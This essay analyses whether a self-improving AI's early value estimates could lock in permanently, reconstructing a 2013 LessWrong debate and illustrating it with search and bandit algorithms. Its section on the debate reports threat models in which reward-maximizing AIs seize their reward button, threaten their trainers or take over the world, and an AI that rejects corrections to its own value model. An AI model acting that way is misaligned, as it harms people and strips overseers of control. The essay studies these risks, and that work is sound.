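# Path dependence in a self-improving AI: can an early estimate of value become a permanent one?

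## The argument and the terms it uses

A self-improving AI is a system that changes its own code, training or methods and then uses the changed version to make further changes. Each version helps determine the next, so an early choice can shape much of what follows. This is called path dependence, which means that the final result depends on the order of early events as well as on the problem itself. Path dependence becomes lock-in if nothing in the system's later operation undoes the effect.

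A system with limited time has to guess which options are valuable enough to deserve its attention, and some of its first guesses will be bad. In 2013 a commenter called broolucks argued on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, that such a system might never correct its bad guesses, however intelligent it became. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this plainly wrong. Their exchange is only a handful of comments long, and it uses words like "utility" and "reward" in more than one sense, so the terms need to be clarified before the argument is examined.

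### A climber in fog

Suppose a climber wants to reach the highest peak in a mountain range. In thick fog, she can see only a few steps ahead, but she carries an altimeter. The range represents a search space, the set of all options a system could in principle consider. For an AI, the options might be chess moves, bridge designs or new versions of its own program, and height represents how good each one is. Such spaces are usually far too big to search completely. A program only 1,000 bits long has 2^1000 possible variants, or about 10^301, while the observable universe has an estimated 10^80 atoms.

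Her simplest strategy is to walk uphill until every further step leads down. She stops at a local optimum, which is better than everything near it but perhaps not the best of all. The global optimum is the best option in the whole search space by a stated measure. Here, it is the top of the highest mountain. The 2013 discussion mostly uses "minimum" where this account uses "optimum", because people who train neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of internal weights) tend to measure error, which they want to be low. Turning the landscape upside down doesn't change the problem.

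She can do better than blind climbing if she has heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing which options to examine first, or at all. A heuristic such as "stay on this side of the river" saves her days of walking, but it may be wrong. She can also explore, which means trying an option to learn its value instead of taking the one that now looks best. For example, she might spend a day in an unknown valley rather than on the best hill she has found so far.

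She also has a map, on which she writes the altimeter reading for each square she has walked and a guess for every other square. The figure on a square is her value estimate, her current guess of how much of what she wants an option will give her. For a place she has never seen, the guess can only come from her prior, which is the set of probabilities an agent gives to hypotheses before it has evidence. Write U(x) for the true height of a place x and V(x) for the figure on her map. She cares about U(x), but she can only use V(x) to decide where to go. Suppose she stands on a 900-meter hill, and the highest mountain, across the river, is 3,000 meters high but marked as 400 on her map. She stays where she is, and no reading she takes on her own hill will change the 400.

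Her map is wrong by her own standard, because she wants height and has misjudged it. That standard is her utility function, the measure an agent uses to rank outcomes for their own sake. If she had instead come to love hills with oak trees, her map could be perfect and she would still stay on the low hill, without making any mistake. Someone who saw only where she stood could not tell the two cases apart.

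Reward, a separate concept, is the signal that a training process uses to adjust a system. Suppose the climber began as a novice, and a guide praised her over the radio whenever she gained height. The praise shaped her habits, but she might have come to want height, praise, or being near the oak trees that happened to grow where she was when she heard it. Which of these she wants depends on how she learned, and the guide cannot determine it just from the instructions he meant to give.

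### The exchange under Bensinger's post

Rob Bensinger's "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (LessWrong, September 6, 2013) answers Richard Loosemore's argument that an AI would never have become powerful if it were so confused that it took "maximize human pleasure" as an order to put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Bensinger replied that a superintelligence could know exactly what its programmers meant but not care, and still act on whatever utility function it had inherited from its first version, which he called the seed. The programmers wrote the seed when they understood human values poorly, and that poor understanding remains the cause of what the grown system does.

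This already contains a strong claim about path dependence. If the seed's utility function has a flaw, every later version will judge proposed changes by the flawed function and find no reason to repair it. However, Bensinger assumed that programmers write down the seed's utility function, while Yudkowsky and broolucks disagree about a system that gets its aims from training, without anyone writing them down.

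The argument started from an optimistic comment, which pointed out that operators would punish over-literal readings of their instructions from the beginning. If someone asked an AI for a sweater and it knitted the smallest possible one, operators would scrap it long before it became superintelligent. An AI that survived years of such training would show people its plans and ask permission before doing anything they might dislike.

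Yudkowsky replied that a reward-seeking system would also do all of this while it was weak. If it has learned to avoid whatever makes its humans type "Bad AI!", its only option while weak is to ask for clarification, but once it is powerful enough, it can stop them from typing. Yudkowsky's model for this was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build AIXI because it would need unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky wrote that agents of this kind wipe out their users and seize their own reward buttons as soon as they can do so safely. He thought the danger was that good behavior in a weak system doesn't reliably show that the system is working as intended.

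Other writers have made much the same claim about the button. According to *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games*, Daniel Dewey showed in 2011 that AIXI-like agents will in general locate and modify the parts of their environment that generate their rewards. If the reward comes from human users, the agent will try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2020 conference paper, describes an agent that takes over the world and then gives itself maximal reward for the rest of its lifetime, and it calls such hijacking the correct behavior for a reward maximizer. Both works start from an agent that already maximizes reward. Steven Byrnes starts earlier, with training, in *Reward button alignment* (2025). He says that training with a physical button would generally produce an AI that wants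 people to press it, much as a few doses of an addictive drug leave a person or an animal wanting more. He adds that such an AI would want to seize the button and wipe out humanity. Hutter, who created AIXI, was less certain. He warned that very intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten their human teachers, but where reward serves the agent's survival, he expected AIXI to resist tampering with the signal because tampering would be unlikely to help it survive.

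The answer from broolucks went to the step that Dewey's result takes for granted, namely that training yields a maximizer of reward. AIXI would not get stuck in a local optimum, broolucks granted, but most realistic training methods would get a system stuck. Early in training, the system would settle on the idea that its reward consists in doing what humans want. That idea would then become the filter for everything else it considered. The thought of pressing the button directly would have to pass through the same filter, which would reject it offhand. The system could go on getting smarter without spending any effort on getting out. (The commenter thought this a good thing, since people would want an AI to stay in that particular place.)

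In support, broolucks offered a human parallel. Many people would refuse a dopamine drip, supposedly because they misconceive what their own reward is, and the misconception penalizes any attempt to think of it differently. But people can refuse the drip without any misconception, which weakens the parallel. Bill Hibbard, in an explanation that *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games* also reports, says most people avoid drugs because they use their models of the world to foresee what addiction would do to their motives, and they dislike the result by their current preferences. Another commenter objected that broolucks had changed the subject from an agent that maximizes a reward signal to a "value learner", which treats the signal as evidence about what it ought to value.

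Yudkowsky's reply had two parts. He first advised some practical experience of programming AI, because it is hard to get an algorithm to form the category one intends from the examples one gives it, and he called the story a fantasy of convenience. This part is about where the system would settle. If he is right, the system would probably not settle on "do what humans want", but it might still settle on something else and stay there. The second part was about staying. If an AI were stuck in a local minimum of its own utility gradient, and the fact was obvious to a human, then "this condition would not last past it becoming smarter than you". (A gradient is the direction in which the ground rises or falls most steeply.)

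The first of broolucks' two longer answers contains most of the argument in its general form. broolucks wrote that an AI that reliably finds global optima is "basically impossible" because the space of options is too large. An efficient AI has to shut down parts of that space, and it cannot spend much thought on which parts. At first it will probably rely on heuristics that follow its own trajectory: the longer it has gone in one direction, the less effort it will put into others, and the less likely it becomes to turn around. It may keep itself out of far-fetched regions by "arbitrarily lowering their utility". This may put up walls between it and the best option that it never expected to have to tear down and later cannot. The system might even know that it was stuck and not care. A rational part of it might point to the reward button while the inertia of everything else pushed back, on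 the ground that there had never been a problem here.

As evidence, broolucks offered personal experience with AI but no experiment or citation. In that experience, neural networks fall into a local minimum early and never get out, and many other algorithms of the time behave the same way. But broolucks claimed only that the outcome "might very well" happen and should not be dismissed, and accepted that Yudkowsky could turn out to be right.

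### Intended, literal and derived goals

Another commenter then questioned the appeal to existing algorithms. The commenter agreed that most algorithms fail early, but said the discussion was about AIs that people have already made capable of improving themselves, which excludes those early failures. The objection is fair, because we can learn little about a program that has passed many rounds of self-improvement from one that freezes after an hour of training. But it does not rule out a system that is highly capable and still stuck in one respect. The second long answer is an attempt to describe such a system.

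In this answer broolucks separates three goals. X is what the designers intend, for example that the AI do what humans want. Y is the literal goal that their training setup specifies, which with a reward button might be "seize control of the reward button". Z is the derived goal, which the trained system ends up pursuing. The same objecting commenter had supplied a good example of the gap between X and Y. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered his program Eurisko in a simulated naval warfare tournament, where each player designs a fleet within a fixed budget. According to the thread, the program won with swarms of tiny unarmored boats, each carrying one large weapon. The organizers had intended a contest of sensible fleets (X), but their rules rewarded any fleet that won (Y).

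Yudkowsky and others noticed that designers who aim at X often specify Y, and they concluded that the AI would pursue Y. According to broolucks, that conclusion holds only for perfect maximizers, which cannot exist. An imperfect learning procedure given Y produces a system that pursues something else, Z. Z does not necessarily depend on the system's intelligence, because it can be an artifact of the system's initial trajectory. Nobody can say what Z is without knowing the details of the training, and it might even coincide with X, so nobody can be confident that the AI will grab the button.

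The second answer uses its own landscape metaphor. An optimizer that accounts for the effort of searching will probably overestimate the height of its own mountain and underestimate the height of others. Intelligence may not correct these errors, even if that is its purpose, because the designers have to build it on some mountain, and broolucks claims that an intelligence built on mountain Z will neither see nor care about mountain Y. In the climbing example, this means that the novice's first hour with the radio determines what she later uses her expert skill for.

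Suppose that a self-improving AI has modeled its reward wrongly and considers changing the model. It will make the change only if it predicts more reward from changing than from leaving things alone. That prediction comes from the model it is thinking of replacing, which predicts no gain. If V is the system's present way of scoring options, then V also scores the option "replace V by V′". A change that would score very well under V′ may look worthless under V. Intelligence does not help, on this view, because it is "twice removed from the real reward". It serves the system's desires, which depend on an internal prediction of reward, and that prediction is wrong. (Another commenter developed a similar idea with a robot arm that writes prime numbers on a blackboard.) Designers could even create this situation on purpose, broolucks suggested, by wiring the prediction directly into the place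 where the reward arrives. The system would then predict no reward for modifying itself, and it would remain stable.

This second answer states flatly that once Z is in control, "it will become impossible to displace", which the first answer treated only as a possibility worth taking seriously. Nothing in between justifies the stronger wording. The scoring step shows how a system could reject a correction when its present model scores that correction badly, but not that every mistaken model scores every correction badly. For example, a climber whose map of the mountains is wrong may still be right about the benefits of a better map.

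### The argument as numbered premises

Put in order, and with the side issues removed, the argument runs as follows.

1. A system that faces a very large search space must narrow its search.
2. Early narrowing follows the path that the system has already taken.
3. The narrowing works by lowering the value that the system gives to unexplored regions.
4. A region whose value the system has lowered may contain the global optimum.
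5. When the system becomes more intelligent, it judges its options by the lowered values.
6. The system therefore treats its early optimum as the global one, for good.

The first five are premises and the sixth is the conclusion. They differ a good deal in how well supported they are. Nobody in the exchange disputed premise 1, and it would be difficult to, given how large the numbers are. Premise 2 is a guess about which heuristics a young system would use, and broolucks called it likely "at least at first". It is plausible for anything that learns by making small adjustments to what it already does, but false for a search that regularly restarts from a random point.

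The argument also needs premise 3, which is easy to overlook. Premise 1 establishes only that the system must skip most options. Premise 3 adds that it does so by lowering their value, which could be true of some systems and false of others. The climber, for example, might mark the far side of the river "unknown" because she has no time to go there now, or she might mark it "400 meters". She stays on her hill today either way. But if someone later gives her faster legs, she will have a reason to explore the far side if she wrote "unknown" and a reason not to if she wrote "400 meters".

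Premise 4 is a modest assumption. If the system lowers values without much thought, as broolucks supposes, nothing prevents it from lowering the value of the best option along with the rest, though it may avoid this by luck. The conclusion is therefore only about what might happen to a self-improving AI, unless someone adds an estimate of how often the best option ends up behind a wall.

Most of the dispute is about premise 5. An agent could become more intelligent without changing its old value estimates, or partly by revising them. One commenter in the thread expected revision, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent agent with a long life ahead of it would work out that it gains most in total by spending a small fraction of its time on places whose reward is very uncertain, and the rest on the best place it has found. Such an agent would keep sending scouts across the river. In reply,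 broolucks could say that this reasoning applies only to places that look uncertain, and a place does not look uncertain if the agent is confident that its value is low. Much then depends on how confident the agent is in its early estimates, which the 2013 comments leave open.

The words "for good" in the conclusion require more than premises 1 to 5. Those premises could all be true of a system that stays on the wrong mountain for a long time and then leaves it because a component failed or an operator intervened. Permanence also requires that no such event ever changes the lowered values, or that the system restores them whenever one does.

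The argument is also ambiguous about whether the AI or its training procedure does the narrowing. In the first of the longer answers, the AI searches for plans and rules out whatever looks far-fetched. In the second, the training procedure does most of the narrowing, by abandoning branches as it searches for a good system. The premises fit both readings, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. Evidence that training methods get stuck, for example, would not show that a trained system gets stuck in its own planning.

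### Yudkowsky's objection and its two conditions

Yudkowsky's one-sentence objection applies only to an error that is obvious to us and is also an error by the AI's own utility. Suppose a spectator in a clear spot can see the 3,000-meter mountain while the climber sits on her 900-meter hill. If her eyesight becomes better than his, she should see the mountain too, and because she wants height, she will set off for it. When both conditions hold, the objection is hard to reject, because a more intelligent system could presumably carry out whatever process let a human notice the mistake.

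The first condition leaves out errors that nobody can see. If the best option lies somewhere no human has thought of looking, we cannot infer that the AI will look there just because it is smarter than humans. An AI might correct every mistake its designers can point to and still leave the largest one uncorrected. That would be enough for the general form of broolucks' conclusion, which does not require anyone to notice the missed optimum.

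The second condition excludes cases in which the AI has come to want something else. In the reward button example, if the AI's own utility is Y, it makes a mistake by leaving the button alone, and Yudkowsky expects it to discover the mistake. If its own utility is Z, and Z is doing what humans want, leaving the button alone is not a mistake. The phrase "its own utility" could mean either, and the two writers seem to have interpreted it differently.

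This is a problem for the reply that the AI might know it was stuck and not care. Suppose the climber wants height and comes to fully believe that a higher mountain stands across the river. Then the 400 on her map has already become 3,000, and she will go unless the crossing is too hard to be worth it. If she believes it and still has no desire to go, she did not want height. The reply could therefore be true of an agent with a different goal, to which the objection does not apply, or of a divided system, like the one in broolucks' tug-of-war, where one part has the correct figure and another part decides where to walk. It cannot be true of a single agent with a settled goal and a mistaken estimate.

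The objection is about what would happen by the time the AI had become smarter than us, so it also depends on the assumption that the AI gets that far. A self-improving system also searches among ways of improving itself. If it undervalued the best of these early on, it might stop improving before it reached the level at which the objection begins to apply.

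## How undervaluing unexplored options can hide the best one

The first four premises are about search, which computer scientists have studied since the 1950s. In small problems, their methods let us calculate exactly how wrong an estimate has to be before it hides the best option. A search can skip most of its options without missing the best one if its estimates of them err on the high side. Learning by trial tends to leave underestimates uncorrected, and this is where broolucks' argument is strongest.

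### Ordering a search and restricting it

Premise 1 needs no further defense, but a system can skip an option without losing anything. A driver who wants the shortest route from Paris to Lyon can ignore the roads of Norway, because even a straight road there and back would be too long.

Pohl (1970), in *Heuristic Search Viewed as Path Finding in a Graph*, informally defined a heuristic as any device that makes a search more efficient by "either restricting the region searched or appropriately ordering the search". The climber in the fog orders her search if she lists every valley she has heard of and visits the most promising one first, and she restricts it if she crosses valleys off the list. Either way, she stays out of most valleys this week, but a bad guess does more harm if she crosses valleys off. She can still visit a valley she ranked too low if the others disappoint her, but she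 won't reconsider one she has crossed off.

In the 2013 comments, broolucks wrote of walls and closed-off regions, which suggests a restricted search. But broolucks also wrote of lowered utility, which suggests an ordered search, where the system could still reach the undervalued region if everything else looked worse.

### How large the error has to be

The best-known ordering method is A* (pronounced "A star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. It looks for the cheapest route from a start to a goal and keeps a list of partial routes. For each partial route it adds two numbers:

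f = g + h

Here g is the cost of the route so far, and h is a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. At every step, A* removes the partial route with the lowest f from the list, extends it to each neighboring place, and adds the longer routes to the list. It stops when the route it removes already reaches the goal. Because these numbers are costs, setting h too high undervalues an unexplored option.

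Suppose two roads lead from a start S, one to A and one to B. The road to A has length 1, and the goal is another 9 from there. The road to B has length 3, and the goal is another 3 from there. The route through A has length 10, and the route through B has length 6. Let the estimates of the remaining distance be h(A) = 7, which is slightly too low, and h(B) = 3, which is exact. The estimated total f is then 1 + 7 = 8 for A and 3 + 3 = 6 for B. A* extends B, reaches the goal by a route of length 6, and stops, because A's estimated total of 8 is higher.

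Now suppose the estimate for B is worse, with h(B) = 6 and so f(B) = 9. A* tries A first and finds a route of cost 10. Because B is still on the list at 9, A* then extends B and finds the route of cost 6. It returns the route of cost 10 without looking beyond B only if h(B) exceeds 7, which puts f(B) above 10. The true cost from B is 3, so the estimate has to be too high by more than 4, which is the difference in cost between the two routes.

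In general, if h is never too high by more than e, A* never returns a route that costs more than the cheapest one plus e. Until A* finds the cheapest route, some part of that route is on the list with an f of at most the cheapest cost plus e, and A* will take it before anything with a higher f. When e = 0, h never exceeds the true remaining cost, and A* returns a cheapest route. The textbook section *Informed (Heuristic) Search* proves this classic guarantee for networks where each place has a limited number of neighbors and every step costs more than some fixed positive amount. In an example there, A* finds a route of cost 11 while a road to a place called C is on the list with an f of 12. A* never explores beyond C, however large the network there, and loses nothing because any route through C would cost at least 12.

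This limits how much premise 4 supports the argument. A region with a lowered value may well contain the global optimum, but an ordered search misses it only if the error is larger than the margin by which the best option wins. If the best option is only slightly better than the runner-up, a small error can hide it, but then the system loses little. Hiding a far better option takes a very large error. The climber's map had an error that large. It listed a 3,000-meter mountain at 400 meters, which was 2,600 meters too low, and the mountain was only 2,100 meters higher than her hill.

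A restricted search offers less protection. Ruml's lecture slides, *Suboptimal Heuristic Search*, describe beam search, which searches level by level and keeps only a fixed number of options at each. Keeping fewer options usually makes it faster, but it then has no guarantee of finding the best one. The table compares A* with a beam search that keeps only the option with the lowest f.

| h(B) | What A* extends | Cost of the route A* returns | Cost of the route the beam search returns |
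|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | B | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | A, then B | 6 | 10 |
| 8 | A | 10 | 10 |

At h(B) = 6, both methods start with A, but only A* still has B on its list when A turns out badly. The beam search can lose the better route even when it isn't undervalued. If h(B) is correct and h(A) is a very optimistic 1, then f(A) is 2 and f(B) is 6, and the beam search drops B. So a system can miss the best option without premise 3, simply by dropping it from memory. But such a system's estimate of B isn't mistaken, so nothing would stop it from exploring B if it came across B again with more memory to spare. Some programs can recover options they have dropped. One in Ruml's slides, which works to a deadline, discards options that it seems to have no time for and recovers some of them if it runs out of others.

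A third method, depth-first branch and bound, comes closer to what broolucks described. The program follows one road as far as it can before trying another, and it stores the cost of the best complete route so far. It discards any partial route whose f is at least that high. If h is never too high, the last route it finds has the lowest cost. With h(B) = 8 in the graph above, a program that tries A first finds the route of cost 10, calculates 3 + 8 = 11 for B, and discards B for good. If it tries B first, it finds the route of cost 6 and discards A, whose f is 8.

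The roads and the errors are the same in both runs, and the program gives a different final answer only because it checked the roads in a different order. In the first run, it also reports its early optimum as the global one. This program is small enough to run by hand, and it shows all of broolucks' argument except the claim about intelligence. The effect requires both an overestimate of at least 4 and a rule for discarding options. With h(B) = 3, the program arrives at 6 in either order.

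### Exaggeration with a known limit

Programmers could avoid this problem by keeping all their estimates optimistic. The standard method is to solve an easier version of the task and use the answer as the estimate. For example, the straight-line distance between two towns can't be longer than the road. But optimistic estimates make the search slow, because A* has to extend every partial route whose estimated total length, f, is below the length of the shortest route. Ruml concludes that optimal search is impractical for this reason.

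Pohl calculated how much a search can grow as its estimates get worse, using an infinite tree in which every node leads to two new ones and the goal is k steps from the root. If h can be wrong by up to e steps in either direction, a search that gives g and h equal weight extends up to 2^e × k + 1 nodes. For a goal 20 steps away, that means up to 21 nodes with a perfect estimate, 161 with errors of up to 3 steps, and more than 20,000 with errors of up to 10.

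Programmers therefore often exaggerate h on purpose. Weighted A*, which Ruml traces to Pohl's paper, replaces f with

f′ = g + b × h

where b is greater than 1. Places that seem far from the goal now seem even farther, so the search hurries along whichever route looks closest to finishing. This is premise 3 as ordinary engineering practice. However, the damage has a limit. If h itself is never too high, weighted A* returns a route that costs at most b times as much as the cheapest one. To see why, let C be the cost of the route it returns and C* the cost of the cheapest route, and let p be the part of the cheapest route that was on the list when the search stopped. Then

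C ≤ g(p) + b × h(p) ≤ b × (g(p) + h(p)) ≤ b × C*

The first step holds because the search took its answer off the list before p, the second because b is greater than 1, and the third because h is never too high.

In the graph, let h(A) = 1 and h(B) = 3. With b = 2, f′(B) is 3 + 2 × 3 = 9, which is lower than the 10 for the route through A, so the search goes back to B and finds the better route. With b = 3, f′(B) is 3 + 3 × 3 = 12, so the search stops at the route through A. Its total of 10 is well within the limit of 3 × 6 = 18.

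A program that exaggerates this way can still work out how much it may be missing if it keeps the original figures. When the search with b = 3 stops at 10, B is still on the list with an original f of 6. No route can cost less than the lowest original f on the list, so the program can report that it has found a route of cost 10 and that a route of cost 6 may exist. Keeping both sets of figures need not make a program perform worse. Ruml describes RR-d, a method by Fickert, Gu and Ruml, which alternates between three lists and uses one of them to raise this lower limit. With b = 1.5, it solved 1,025 of 1,652 planning competition problems, while weighted A* solved 995.

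The system that broolucks imagined lowers its values "arbitrarily" and keeps no record of having done so. A better design would record the value of the far side of the river as something like "400 for now, possibly as high as 3,500." But a system can only supply the second figure if it can put an upper limit on how good an unexplored option could be. For roads, straight-line distance provides that limit. Nobody has an equivalent for new versions of an AI's own program, where any justifiable upper limit on an untried idea may be too high to rule anything out. The system must then either do a hopeless amount of searching or undervalue unexplored options with no known limit on the error, so premise 3 is more plausible for self-improvement than for route planning.

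### How a search leaves a local minimum

If b keeps growing, g eventually stops mattering and the search follows h alone. This is greedy best-first search, the closest match in this field to a system that always heads wherever things look best. It can get stuck forever. In one graph in *Informed (Heuristic) Search*, it circles endlessly among three places that all look close to the goal. A* starts out in the same loop, but every lap adds to g until a different road looks better. Pohl proved that any weight on g, however small, is enough for the search to find a route, provided one exists and each place has a limited number of neighbors. The route may be a poor one, but the search can't stay in the loop forever, because g grows with every lap while every estimate is finite.

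Greedy search can also escape a local minimum if it remembers where it has been, though it may take a long time. *Speedy versus Greedy Search* (Wilt and Ruml, 2014) defines a local minimum as a region from which every path to a goal passes through a place with a higher h, the estimated cost of reaching the goal. A greedy search that starts inside one has to expand every place in the region before it gets out. Wilt and Ruml measured these regions in two versions of a three-by-four sliding-tile puzzle, which had the same possible moves but different move costs and therefore different estimates. When every move cost the same, the largest local minimum held 392 positions, and the search expanded an average of 801 positions before it solved the puzzle. When moving tile number n cost 1/n, the largest held 51,532 positions and the average rose to 93,010.

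Wilt and Ruml also proved that greedy search never extends a place whose h is higher than the lowest rim it must cross to reach a goal, because it finds a goal first and stops. If the best solution lies behind a higher rim, the search will never reach it, no matter how many places it keeps on its list. This is a clear case of premise 4, although greedy search is not designed to find the best solution.

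An agent that has to act before it has finished planning can't keep a complete list of options and jump between them. It has to move from one place to the next. Richard Korf's Learning Real-Time A* (LRTA*) is a method for such agents, described in *Achieving Goals Quickly Using Real-time Search* (Kiesel, Burns and Ruml, 2015). The agent looks a short way ahead, moves toward the place from which the goal seems easiest to reach, and updates its estimate for the place it is leaving. Korf's original rule records the estimate for the second-best move, but a rule that records the estimate for the best move is easier to follow by hand.

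Suppose a robot stands at Q. P, on one side, is a dead end separated from the goal only by a wall. R, on the other side, is 4 steps from the goal by a roundabout path. The robot's map shows both P and Q as 1 step from the goal, as if the wall weren't there, and correctly shows R as 4 steps away. Each move counts as 1 step.

| Robot is at | Cost to the goal by each move | New estimate for this place | Robot moves to |
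|---|---|---|---|
| Q | via P: 1 + 1 = 2; via R: 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 | P |
| P | via Q: 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 | Q |
| Q | via P: 1 + 3 = 4; via R: 5 | 4 | P |
| P | via Q: 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 | Q |
| Q | via P: 1 + 5 = 6; via R: 5 | 5 | R |

The robot walks into the dead end twice and then leaves, because each visit raises the estimate for the place where the robot stands until the way out looks better. As Kiesel and colleagues report, Korf proved that the agent can never cycle forever as long as every move raises the estimate by at least some fixed amount. So even a badly undervalued exit only delays the robot. If the map put R at 100 instead of 4, the robot would walk into the dead end 50 times before getting out.

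This looks like a direct answer to broolucks, because the walls come down through experience, without the robot becoming any smarter. But it works only because the robot was too optimistic about P and could discover its mistake by going there. Suppose Q had another exit, T, which is really 2 steps from the goal but which the map puts at 50. The robot would leave through R, reach the goal, and never find out that T is closer. If it made the same trip every day, its estimate for R would stay at the correct 4 and its estimate for T would stay at 50.

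The robot is also penalized for every step until it reaches the goal, so it can't settle in a dead end. The climber can settle on her hill because its height exactly matches her map every day.

### Why overestimates disappear and underestimates stay

Often an agent can learn what an option is worth only by choosing it. Suppose a learner has a safe option that always pays 0.5 and a risky one that pays 1 six times in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.6. The learner doesn't know this average. It starts with the risky option and keeps choosing it as long as the average payment so far is at least 0.5. Two-thirds of learners that follow this sensible-sounding rule will end up permanently choosing the safe option.

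The learner quits the first time that failures outnumber successes. Four in ten learners fail on the first try and quit immediately, while others succeed at first and quit after a later bad streak. By a standard result for random walks, the chance that failures ever outnumber successes is 0.4/0.6, so two-thirds of learners eventually abandon the risky option even though it is better. If the risky option succeeded only 40% of the time, making it the worse choice, every learner would eventually quit.

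The errors that last are all underestimates. A learner with good luck at the start overestimates the risky option but keeps choosing it, and the later payments bring the average down to 0.6. A learner with bad luck underestimates it and stops collecting the payments that would have brought the average up. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards would not sit on a cold one either. They offered it as another explanation for why people and organizations seem to avoid risk and resist change, which others usually attribute to character or culture. Most of the learners above end up avoiding risk even though they have no dislike of it.

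For premise 3, this means that a system can come to undervalue unexplored regions just by choosing what looks good and learning from what it chooses. Nobody has to design it to do this, and it doesn't have to do it to save effort. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extended the theory to learners who still try an option they think is inferior, but less often. Their beliefs are biased in the same way. But a learner who returns to the risky option once in every thousand choices, forever, will eventually learn its true average. The bias only slows that learner down, while broolucks' conclusion requires a permanent error.

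Premise 2 also looks more plausible when an agent learns from its own choices, because it then knows most about the path it has taken. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a decision-maker who accepts or rejects each of a series of related opportunities. Every acceptance makes the information for the next decision more precise, while a rejection returns the decision-maker to a basic level of knowledge. Past choices then affect later ones even if the decision-maker doesn't prefer the familiar path. But according to Meyer and Zwiebel, acceptances can affect later decisions in two opposing ways. Knowing more about a path doesn't automatically make an agent more likely to stay on it, since the agent may learn that the path is bad.

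A bad experience can close off a whole group of options, not just one, if the learner generalizes from it. Imagine a self-improving program that sorts possible changes to itself by size (large or small) and by the part they affect (its memory or its planner). Only large changes to its memory do harm, and large changes to its planner would help the most. Early on, the program tries a large change to its memory, gets worse, reverses the change and concludes that large changes are bad. From then on it makes only small changes, all of which work. Its rule is correct for three of the four kinds of change, and everything it experiences afterward fits the rule, so it never tries a large change to its planner.

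The psychologists Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis use the term "learning trap" for a false belief that persists despite a great deal of experience. The program's belief is an example, because more experience of the same kind only makes the program more confident. One large change to the planner would be enough to correct the belief, but under the program's rule, making one looks like a bad choice. If the program could observe other programs making large changes, it could correct the belief without taking any risk itself, so the trap depends on the program having no other source of information.

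### What one try is worth

These learners are rather naive, since they judge an option only by its estimated reward and ignore what they might learn by trying it. The commenter who expected a long-lived agent to keep exploring had a smarter agent in mind. Some search programs do take the value of information into account. Ruml's slides describe one called Nancy, which represents each estimate as a probability distribution instead of a single number. It searches where more searching should most reduce the risk of choosing the wrong action, which may not be under the action that currently looks best.

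Suppose an agent chooses between two options at each step. The known option always gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown option either always gives 0.8, which has probability p, or always gives 0.2. Trying it once reveals which, and the agent can then return to the known option, so the try does no lasting harm. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor d between 0 and 1, so a reward one step from now counts d times as much as an immediate one, a reward two steps from now counts d² times as much, and so on.

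On average, the try itself pays 0.2 + 0.6p. Compared with the known option, the agent gives up 0.3 − 0.6p today. In return, it has a chance p of gaining 0.3 at every later step, and those later steps are together worth d/(1 − d) steps today. Trying therefore pays if

0.3p × d/(1 − d) > 0.3 − 0.6p

which simplifies to d > (1 − 2p)/(1 − p) when p is below one half.

| p | Expected payment of the first try | Trying pays if d is above |
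|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.889 |
| 0.01 | 0.206 | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 0.2006 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 0.2 | no value of d |

The commenter was right about patient agents. An agent with d = 0.995 will try an option that has only a 1 percent chance of being good, even though the option's expected payment is less than half of what the agent already gets. But patience makes no difference when p = 0, because the agent is then certain that it has nothing to learn. This is why a patient enough agent will try the first option in the last two rows but never the second, although their expected payments are almost the same, 0.2006 and 0.2.

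So whether an agent ever explores an option depends on both its estimate of the option's value and how much it doubts that estimate, and premise 3 requires almost no doubt. If a system lowers its estimate of a region's value but keeps a reasonable amount of doubt, it will still explore the region later, provided that it expects to run for long enough. If it has no doubt left, it won't explore the region to learn its value, and would go there only by accident, under outside pressure or because it seeks novelty for its own sake.

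Many cases fall between these. If p is one in a billion, the agent needs to care about roughly a billion future steps before one try is worthwhile. And since the number of unexplored options is enormous (premise 1), even a very patient agent could spend its whole existence trying options that each have a tiny chance of being good.

### Optimal learners that settle on the worse option

An agent that does all of these calculations correctly can still get stuck. With p = 0.1 and d = 0.8, the best policy is never to try the unknown option. One time in ten, that option would have yielded 0.8, and the agent will get 0.5 forever instead.

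The same can happen to an agent that does explore. Suppose one try no longer reveals whether the unknown option is good. A good option now gives a reward of 1 eight times in ten, a bad one gives 1 two times in ten, and both give 0 otherwise. The agent starts out thinking the unknown option is equally likely to be good or bad, and the known option still gives 0.5. Each failure divides the odds that the unknown option is good by four, and each success multiplies them by four. After two more failures than successes, the odds are 1 to 16, which is a probability of 1/17, or about 6 percent.

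With d = 0.9, the agent should stop at that point. The earlier formula shows that when d = 0.9, even a try that revealed everything would be worthwhile only if the probability were above about 9 percent, and these tries reveal less. Once the agent stops, it learns nothing more about the unknown option, so it has no reason to start again. The chance that a good option will at some time have two more failures than successes is (0.2/0.8)², or 1 in 16. One in 16 agents that face a good option will therefore abandon it permanently, even though they all follow the best possible policy for their discount factor.

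More patience makes this less common. With d = 0.99, the best policy is to stop once failures outnumber successes by three, and the agent loses a good option 1 time in 64. With d = 0.999, it stops at a difference of five and loses a good option 1 time in 1,024. But as long as the agent discounts the future at all, a long enough streak of bad luck will make another try not worthwhile. In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild studied a problem of this kind, in which a shop has to learn from its own sales which of two prices earns more. Monica Brezzi and Tze Leung Lai studied incomplete learning in a more general setting in 2000.

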